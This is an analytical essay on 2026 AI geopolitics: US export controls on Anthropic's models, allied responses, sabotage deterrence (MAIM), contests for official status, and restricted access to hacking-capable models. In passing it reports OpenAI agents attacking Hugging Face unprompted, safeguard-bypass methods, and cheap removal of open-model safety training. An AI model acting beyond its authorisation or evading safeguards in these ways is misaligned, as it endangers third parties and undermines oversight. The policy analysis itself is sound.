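On 12 June 2026 the US excluded its allies too. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Fable 5 has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards for public use. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut both models down for everyone.

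The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learnt of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that the government wanted to stop everybody from using Fable and used export controls to do it.

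The allies may have been excluded by accident, but they still learnt how easily they could be excluded. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). At the G7 summit the following week, President Macron of France led talks about giving access to "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

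The exclusion was short. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

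A second dispute, over who could test new models first, began in September. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

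Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. Reuters' account of that report, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had responded. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's report.

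This kind of exclusion does little for the American lead, because AISI does not compete with the companies. It could easily make the models less safe, since fewer skilled people would look for faults before release. Testing in the US first is defensible if it takes a few days and lets officials repair vulnerable systems, but the longer it takes, the more scrutiny the models lose.

### Whether allies started to build

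Allies had their own programmes before June. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme supplies computing power to the British company Cosine, which announced plans for a model called Lumen Sovereign on 8 June, four days before the American order. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists uses such as cybersecurity, money-laundering investigations and legal documents. Banks and defence companies that helped plan the model want to run it on their own computers. The suspension came after these plans, so it cannot have caused them, though it may have made them more attractive.

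The clearest moves since June have been joint. In the autumn, Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, and announced a stake in the Toronto AI company Cohere. It is also building a public AI supercomputer under an $890 million programme, BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports. The EU wants to raise €30 billion, mostly from private investors, for seven very large AI data centres, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. The researcher Anton Leicht, whom Clubic cites, thinks Europe and Canada will still depend on the US, where companies are building computing clusters that each use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

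None of these responses resembles a race to the frontier, and cost is an obvious reason. *Capability club*, a proposal by the European think tank ECFR from before India's February summit, says the US and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. The proposal recommends that medium-sized powers pool their money, since catching up is probably too expensive for any one of them.

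Allies also deepened their dependence on American AI while complaining about it. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it kept negotiating for Mythos. A second supplier makes it much easier for allies to give up on building their own models, because they can lose access to one model and still have another. Merging American developers into a single project would remove that alternative and might give allies a stronger reason to build.

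*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the shutdown, argues that a country needs its own frontier AI if the best models give a decisive advantage and the US cannot be trusted to share them. Leicht still thinks allies should seek access deals, but says the evidence for both conditions is growing. If second-best models are good enough, as they are for much ordinary work, a country can use open-weight models instead of paying to develop its own.

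The allies' mild response in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do after a longer exclusion, because they got Fable back in less than three weeks and lacked the computing power to replace it. Britain in 1947, by contrast, faced a ban with no end date and already knew how to make what it wanted. Most of the response to the June order may also still be to come, since programmes of this size take years.

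So far, allies have put as much effort into rules as into computing power. At the UN in September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not sign, but in October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that covers information sharing and may lead to coordinated testing. These efforts don't add another competitor to the race, and they could slow the holder of the privileged position if the US took part.

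### Why a growing lead can invite an attack

China has more reason than the allies to fear what a much stronger US would do. Such a fear can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal, because of what Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The rival knows this and may fight while it still has a chance.

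Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and the leader makes all the offers. If they fight today, the follower has a 40% chance of taking everything, and each side loses 5 whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 35 to the follower and 55 to the leader. Both would be better off with a deal that gives the follower 40 and the leader 60.

But the leader can hand over only 10 before its AI makes it much stronger. The follower's chance of winning a war then falls to 15%. Fighting over the remaining 90 would bring the follower only 8.5, so the leader has no reason to offer more than that. The follower expects 18.5 from waiting and 35 from fighting now, so it attacks. Even a sincere promise of 40 would not help, because the leader would later gain by breaking it.

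Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, the follower would rather wait as long as its chance of winning stays above a third. If the follower's position declined slowly, the leader could compensate it at each step with something the follower could keep, but a sudden shift leaves no time for this.

A privileged position that adds a month to the lead each year is much less provocative than one expected to produce a decisive advantage soon. Rivals' fear also depends on what they expect, so a government could provoke a rival merely by announcing that it was about to win. This makes boasts about a coming superintelligence dangerous, even though they help secure funding.

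A promise of access to a model would do little to reassure China, since the June order cut off even countries that the US calls friends. Chips or equipment already inside a country are harder to take back than model access, though they also make the recipient stronger.

States do not always attack when the theory implies they have a reason to. The US considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China's first nuclear test in 1964 but did not. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the bombing made Iraq more determined and pushed it into a secret weapons programme. Even a successful attack can therefore intensify the race it was meant to stop, by turning an ambiguous project into a hidden and better-funded one.

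### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and that states, knowing this, would not attempt one. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

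The argument starts from what a rival stands to lose. If the project succeeds, its owner might overpower everyone else, and if the owner loses control of the AI, everyone might suffer. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe steps of increasing severity:

- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers covertly damage its software, its chips or its training.
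- The rival openly attacks data centres or their power supply through computer networks.
- If that fails, it bombs the data centres.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI states already deter each other through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that could give it dominance, since data centres are large and hard to defend. The paper wants governments to make MAIM more stable by explaining which projects would provoke a response, placing data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance. If MAIM worked, it would limit the value of a privileged position. A holder could still sell useful AI, but it would gain little from racing towards a system that its rivals would destroy.

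The hardest part for rivals is knowing when to act. They can see a missile launch within minutes, but a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one. They can watch data centres being built, but may miss a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. A state therefore risks acting too late if it waits for certainty, or attacking a harmless product if it doesn't. States also haven't agreed on when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, so a leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war.

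Sabotage is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, because a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses time and money rather than its cities. If it has copies of its model elsewhere, it may lose only a few months. The rival then has to attack again, and the target will be expecting it. Bombing could cause more lasting damage, but a government might doubt that its rival would bomb a nuclear power's territory to stop an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that sabotage need not be certain to deter, since even a moderate chance of losing an expensive project makes pursuing it less attractive.

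Instead of holding back, a leader that expects sabotage can spread out its computers, hide them, or finish before the rival is ready. Stafford and colleagues describe a leader that behaves in much the same way, deploying early because it fears what the follower will do. If the leader responds this way, the threat of sabotage would cause racing instead of preventing it, and the secrecy would make it harder for either side to confirm that the other had slowed down.

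Many of the security measures that protect models from theft also protect them from sabotage. A company that becomes much harder to steal from therefore lengthens its lead and also weakens its rivals' ability to stop it. By the logic of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state might respond by sabotaging the company's work before the new defences are finished.

Another risk is specific to AI. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese data centre during a crisis without being told to, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing could reasonably mistake the attack for the sabotage it should expect under MAIM, and the US government might need days to find out what had happened.

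## How competition for privileged status affects racing

While a government is still deciding whom to favour, the candidates can compete for the privileged position. This competition can speed up a race even if the final award would slow it down.

### What contenders spend on a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard model of such a contest in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). It works like a raffle in which each contender buys as many tickets as it likes. Its chance of winning is its share of all the tickets, and nobody gets a refund. If the prize is worth V and the other contenders spend S in total, a contender that spends x can expect to gain:

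xV/(x + S) − x

It keeps buying tickets until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when SV/(x + S)² = 1. With n equal contenders, S is (n − 1)x, and the condition simplifies to:

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Suppose four companies compete for a privilege worth $10 billion, and each spends $1.875 billion. Together they spend $7.5 billion, three quarters of the privilege's value. Each has a one in four chance of winning, so its expected winnings are $2.5 billion and its expected profit is $625 million.

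If the government first cuts the field to two, total spending falls to $5 billion, but each finalist now spends $2.5 billion. A shortlist could therefore make the remaining companies hastier even as it reduces the total effort. Spending is lower when there is a clear favourite. If one finalist gets three tickets for every dollar and the other gets one, each spends only $1.875 billion, because extra spending is less likely to change the result. American frontier developers are closely matched, so an open contest between them would probably be expensive.

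A developer's incentive to race depends on how much better off it would be winning than losing, so a government can increase that incentive by punishing the losers as well as by rewarding the winner. A company that fears losing access to its customers if it loses the race has as much reason to compete as one that hopes to win a subsidy of the same value.

### What the award rewards

Tullock's model does not specify what contenders spend their money on. If officials choose the company with the best connections, contenders will spend it on lobbyists, which is wasteful but does not speed up AI. If officials choose the most capable developer, contenders will spend it on chips, researchers and larger training runs. In that case, a safety test that delays an impressive demonstration reduces a company's chance of winning.

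If verified safety also counts, its effect on spending depends on how the government combines it with capability. If the government adds the two scores, each contender will put all its money into whichever is cheaper to raise. That will often be capability, since developers already know how to improve it. If the government multiplies the scores instead, a company with no safety work scores zero, so every contender has to invest in both. With exponents of 0.6 on capability and 0.4 on safety, each of the four companies would still spend $1.875 billion, but $750 million of it would go to safety.

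A minimum safety standard, by contrast, makes the companies safer without reducing racing if every contender has to meet it and the most capable one then wins. Each company still spends $1.875 billion on capability, with safety spending on top. The standard can also drive contenders out. If meeting it cost each company $1 billion, which is more than the expected profit of $625 million, four companies could not all afford to compete. Three could, and each would spend about $2.2 billion on capability.

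### When careful competition is stable

Rewarding safety helps only if a developer can afford to be careful while its rivals might not be. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate, meaning that each keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level:

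- High trust: each developer expects the others to be careful.
- Shared upside: all of them do well if all are careful.
- Low exposure: a careful developer loses little if the others are careless.
- Low advantage: a careless developer gains little if the others are careful.
- Shared downside: all of them do badly if all are careless.

The first condition is a probability, and the other four are payoffs. A developer cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from being careful than from being careless, given how likely it thinks the others are to be careful.

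The way a government awards a privilege can change most of these conditions. Suppose two developers compete for the $10 billion prize, and being careful costs a developer $1 billion. Accidents cost each developer an expected $3 billion if one of them is careless and $4 billion if both are. If both are careful or both are careless, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, under three kinds of award that differ in how often a careless developer beats a careful one.

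| What the award mainly rewards | Careless beats careful | Both careful | Only this one careful | Only this one careless | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | 4 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Capability, with some weight on verified safety | 60% | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verified safety | 40% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When capability decides who gets the award, each developer does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 4 by both being careful. When verified safety decides it, each developer always does better by being careful. When safety has some weight but not enough to decide the outcome, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too, so trust matters most in this case.

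Shared losses from accidents can make up for a lack of trust between developers. In the middle case, if accidents cost each developer $5 billion when both are careless, a developer does better by being careful as long as there is any chance that its rival will be too. A larger prize makes trust more necessary in that case. At $20 billion, a developer does better by being careless unless it is certain that its rival will be careful. But when verified safety decides the award, a larger prize gives developers more reason to be careful. A government that can't measure safety well should therefore keep the prize small.

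These numbers are invented, and real developers can be careful to varying degrees. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and add that companies may also be unsure whether a rival has broken an agreement. But they expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can build trust and punish a breach. A single, permanent award removes much of that benefit, since the loser has no later round to respond in. If the government reviews the privilege every year, the holder has a reason to stay careful, but the companies also have to compete for it every year.

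Verification also matters, because a company can easily promise safety without delivering it. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation programmes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects power plants, and people generally consider it more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. This may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose penalties. The outside auditors in the White House Accord might eventually verify AI companies' safety work, but no such regulator backs the accord.

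### The awards of 2026

In 2026, the US government created or discussed several kinds of official status that did not all reward the same thing. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of frontier models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), agencies had 60 days to create a voluntary framework and a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then let federal evaluators use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

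The order does not require companies to wait 30 days or get approval before releasing a model. A model qualifies as "covered" by being good at cyber tasks, including attacks. If customers came to see "covered" as a mark of quality, developers would have a reason to reach the threshold sooner. The review might reward careful work, but only after the developer had built a dangerous model.

In July, the dispute moved to who could use the models early. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of its similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and calls the government's programme Gold Eagle.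 The White House denied having that kind of control and called participation "voluntary".

Both accounts could be accurate. The June order gives the government no veto, but a company might still find it hard to refuse a request from officials who had forced Anthropic to shut down two models a month earlier. OpenAI said in June that it shared its list of early users with the government, which supports part of CNBC's account. But the claim that OpenAI needed approval for the list rests on two anonymous sources.

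By September, membership of the "trusted partner" programme was among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which also describes confusion outside the administration about how the programme works. Most contenders are customers, such as banks, that cannot win a place by training a frontier model faster, so the list probably adds little to racing directly. If companies don't know the criteria, they also have no particular reason to improve their security in order to qualify, and may do better by hiring someone who knows the officials.

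Secrecy is a larger problem in the review framework, because the framework applies to developers. The administration finished it on 1 August, 60 days after the order, but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites a Semafor report that the White House had previewed it to selected technology companies and generally excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies.

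The Next Web reported that the framework does not yet cover open models, which would make the exclusion of open-source developers less surprising. Smaller companies with closed models have a stronger complaint, because they cannot prepare for requirements they have not read, while a large competitor that has read them can plan its testing around them. The government has a good reason to keep the cyber test itself secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. But it could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the kinds of precautions that count, without which excluded developers have no way to compete on safety under the framework.

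### National champions

The most explicit plan for official favour appeared on 15 November, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, citing the Commerce Department's website, reports that the chosen companies could receive faster export licences, federal financing and government support abroad.

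These benefits closely match those of an existing programme for exporting American AI. The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The department designated the first 33 groups on 16 November, the day after the Journal's report, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. The article describes the list of national champions as a further plan, but the two may be the same programme or parts of one.

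Inconsistent use of the term "national champion" adds to the confusion. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) uses "National Champion Enterprises" to mean foreign companies. As an exception, the department may let one supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package for its home country. The Journal used "national champions" to mean American companies.

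The call for proposals also shows that the export designation fits Tullock's model poorly. The department does not rank proposals with a fixed formula. It promises to designate every one it finds to be in the national interest, and groups that fail can revise their proposals and try again. One group's success therefore does not directly reduce another's chances, although a designation becomes less valuable as more groups receive it.

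The department considers whether a proposal would promote American AI abroad, along with national security and cybersecurity standards. The programme's criteria don't reward having the most capable model. A group seeking to improve its chances might therefore spend more on protecting its systems from intruders. The criteria don't include testing whether the models behave as intended, so the programme gives groups little reason to invest in that part of safety. It could also add to racing later if larger foreign sales paid for larger training runs.

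From 30 November, groups could also apply to be designated for a particular foreign deal. These designations might produce more competition, because a buyer that needs one system will usually choose one supplier. Companies would still be competing for a sale, though, and one might win it by offering an existing product at a lower price.

### Whether companies changed course to win status

To show that a company raced for status, a researcher would need its original schedule, as with Anthropic's training delay, and evidence that it moved the dates earlier after learning of the award. Internal messages giving the award as the reason would strengthen the case. Without them, the researcher could compare companies competing for the status with similar ones that were ineligible. A burst of releases before an application deadline would be weak evidence, since frontier developers release models every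 few weeks anyway.

The same comparison would work for safety. If an award rewarded security, we would expect contenders to add the specific protections named in its criteria after the government published those criteria, and to do so more often than other companies. If a company cut those protections after winning, that would be especially strong evidence that it had adopted them for the award.

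None of the reports on these awards documents a developer that sped up its research to win status. International Trade Administration (2026) announced 78 applications to the export programme, and a Commerce Department official said this was three times as many as expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). But a group could apply by combining products that its members already sold, so the number of applications reflects the appeal of the status and is only weak evidence about the pace of development.

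The closest documented case is OpenAI's slower release of its GPT-5.6 models. In late June, at the White House's request, OpenAI gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company calling this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI changed its release plans partly to stay on good terms with the government. However, it was not competing with a rival for a limited place, and nothing in its statement suggests that it slowed development of its next model.

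The evidence that companies accepted more safety testing for political reasons is weaker. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements from 2024. This came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The companies can hardly have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have known about the plan before it was reported.

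The agreements reportedly give CAISI versions of the models with weaker or no safeguards, so that it can look for dangerous abilities. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government* suggests that most companies signed to avoid the kind of trouble Anthropic had with the Pentagon. This is a journalist's interpretation, and a company might also want the tests because government experts can find faults its own staff would miss. If the interpretation is right, fear of losing official favour led to more scrutiny of unreleased models, which is the effect a well-designed award should have.

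## Whether restricted access to dangerous models reduces misuse

A developer can create a privileged position without government involvement by giving chosen users a dangerous model before everyone else. Developers have used this practice, called restricted access, mostly for models that are good at hacking. Such a model is as useful to the company that runs a system and can repair it as it is to an attacker. If defenders get the model first, they can fix many of the system's vulnerabilities before attackers can look for them.

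### What a head start is worth

The defenders' head start has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model to chosen defenders.
2. The defenders find flaws and report them to the maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software.
3. The maintainers write patches, and users install them.
4. Outsiders get a comparable model, because a rival releases one, an open-weight model catches up, or somebody leaks or steals the original.

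From then on, attackers can exploit any flaw that users have not patched, including flaws the defenders found months ago.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on repair. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, which is 100 a month, and each patch takes a month to reach users. The total danger is the number of flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw that attackers with the model can exploit for one month.

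| Situation | Flaws open when attackers get the model | Total danger in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody uses it for six months, then everyone gets it | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Defenders get it six months early | 500 | 1,250 |
| Defenders get it first, but it leaks after two months | 900 | 4,050 |
| Defenders get it six months early and repairs are twice as fast | 0 | 0 |

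Keeping the model secret from everyone only postpones the danger. Giving it to defenders six months early reduces the danger by 79%, even though half the flaws are still open when attackers catch up. The first month of exclusivity saves 1,000 flaw-months and the sixth saves 550, because more flaws are open at the start.

But if maintainers could repair only 20 flaws a month, the same head start would reduce the danger by just 22%. The example also leaves out that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The time between publishing a patch and installing it may therefore be especially dangerous, as the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 suggest.

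### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but some outsiders also supported the restriction. The independent developer Willison (2026) did so on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

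Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could search their own systems and open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what partners could publish, but Anthropic relaxed them the following month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

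Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, so the figure shows that they found many flaws but is little evidence of how much safer the software became.

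The record for open-source software is more complete, because Anthropic searched that software directly and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated them in November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
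| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The May figure for possible flaws covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figure includes other Claude models. Between May and November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month, and the maintainers released about 100 patches a month. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, to about 4,460. Clearing it at the same pace would take nearly four years.

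The true backlog is probably less alarming. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and many of the other flaws are minor. Maintainers also repair some flaws without announcing it, and they normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. Still, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers asked it to report more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so the main shortage seems to be people with time to do the work.

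Outsiders can check only part of this. The security company VulnCheck reported in June that Anthropic's dashboard had shown 27 fixed flaws for almost three weeks, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, which will eventually let others confirm that it did not change or invent the finding later.

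Companies fixed flaws faster when the code was their own. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, already public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Nobody knows how serious those flaws were compared with the open-source ones, but the speed suggests that a head start helps most when organisations can fix the flaws they find.

On 2 June, Anthropic widened the group to include about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, were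 among the organisations admitted.

In August, Anthropic extended the cyber abilities of its newer model, Mythos 5, to more defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals on any paid plan have been able to apply for one of the three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members are moving into the "Specialized Access" level. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 invited organisations and opened it to applications within six months.

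### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, restricts access differently. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview itself from the public, whereas OpenAI usually releases a model widely with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, then relaxes the safeguards for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers that the company introduced in August:

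- Daybreak Blue gives defenders its general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins.
- Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cyber security, for researchers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or test a system by attacking it with permission.

Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cyber security more broadly. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a physical security key to log in, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

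OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Daybreak Blue is almost the same as ordinary access, so the important decision is whom to admit to Daybreak Red. But the test is OpenAI's own, and it measures whether a model complies with a request, not how useful its answer is. It also doesn't cover the routine defensive work that Daybreak Blue is for.

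OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give these abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities.

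The rest of Astra was available much sooner. On 3 September OpenAI offered it to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Defenders therefore had the model only a few days before the public did, and the longer restriction on its cyber abilities depends on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could keep trying, but would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring.

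In November OpenAI gave a limited number of Daybreak Red customers a newer specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Reports differ on whether the flaws it found have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop article saying that the model had developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, and that the software's owners had patched all of them. TechCrunch described them as 948 potential issues for which OpenAI had prepared patches. A prepared patch doesn't protect users until a maintainer accepts it and they install it.

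The best evidence that restricted access has reduced misuse comes from Poland. The national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have fixes. These numbers are small and come from a company promoting its product, but they show that the flaws were fixed, which the larger counts of thousands of flaws mostly do not.

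### When the exclusivity ends

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, but at least one rival was faster. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, as comparable. That may overstate GPT-5.5's ability, since it completed a simulated 32-step attack in only two of ten attempts. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, completed it in seven of ten. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival in offensive security therefore seems to have lasted about three months at most.

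Defenders can keep their head start after a rival releases a closed model, if its safeguards work. They lose it when a rival releases an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can cheaply remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by six to seven months. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early October and early November. The date may be later, because the jump in ability in April was unusually large. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Seven months was therefore far too short to patch volunteer-run software, though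 some of the large companies in Glasswing may have repaired most of the flaws they found.

A leak could end a head start much earlier. An attacker who steals the weights can keep using the model, while one who takes over a member's account can use it only until the developer notices and cuts the account off. The risk of a takeover grows with the number of members. If each member had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker in (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one such breach would be 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200. With 5,000, a breach would be almost certain. Members may also misuse the model themselves, which stricter logins would not prevent.

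### Who gets in

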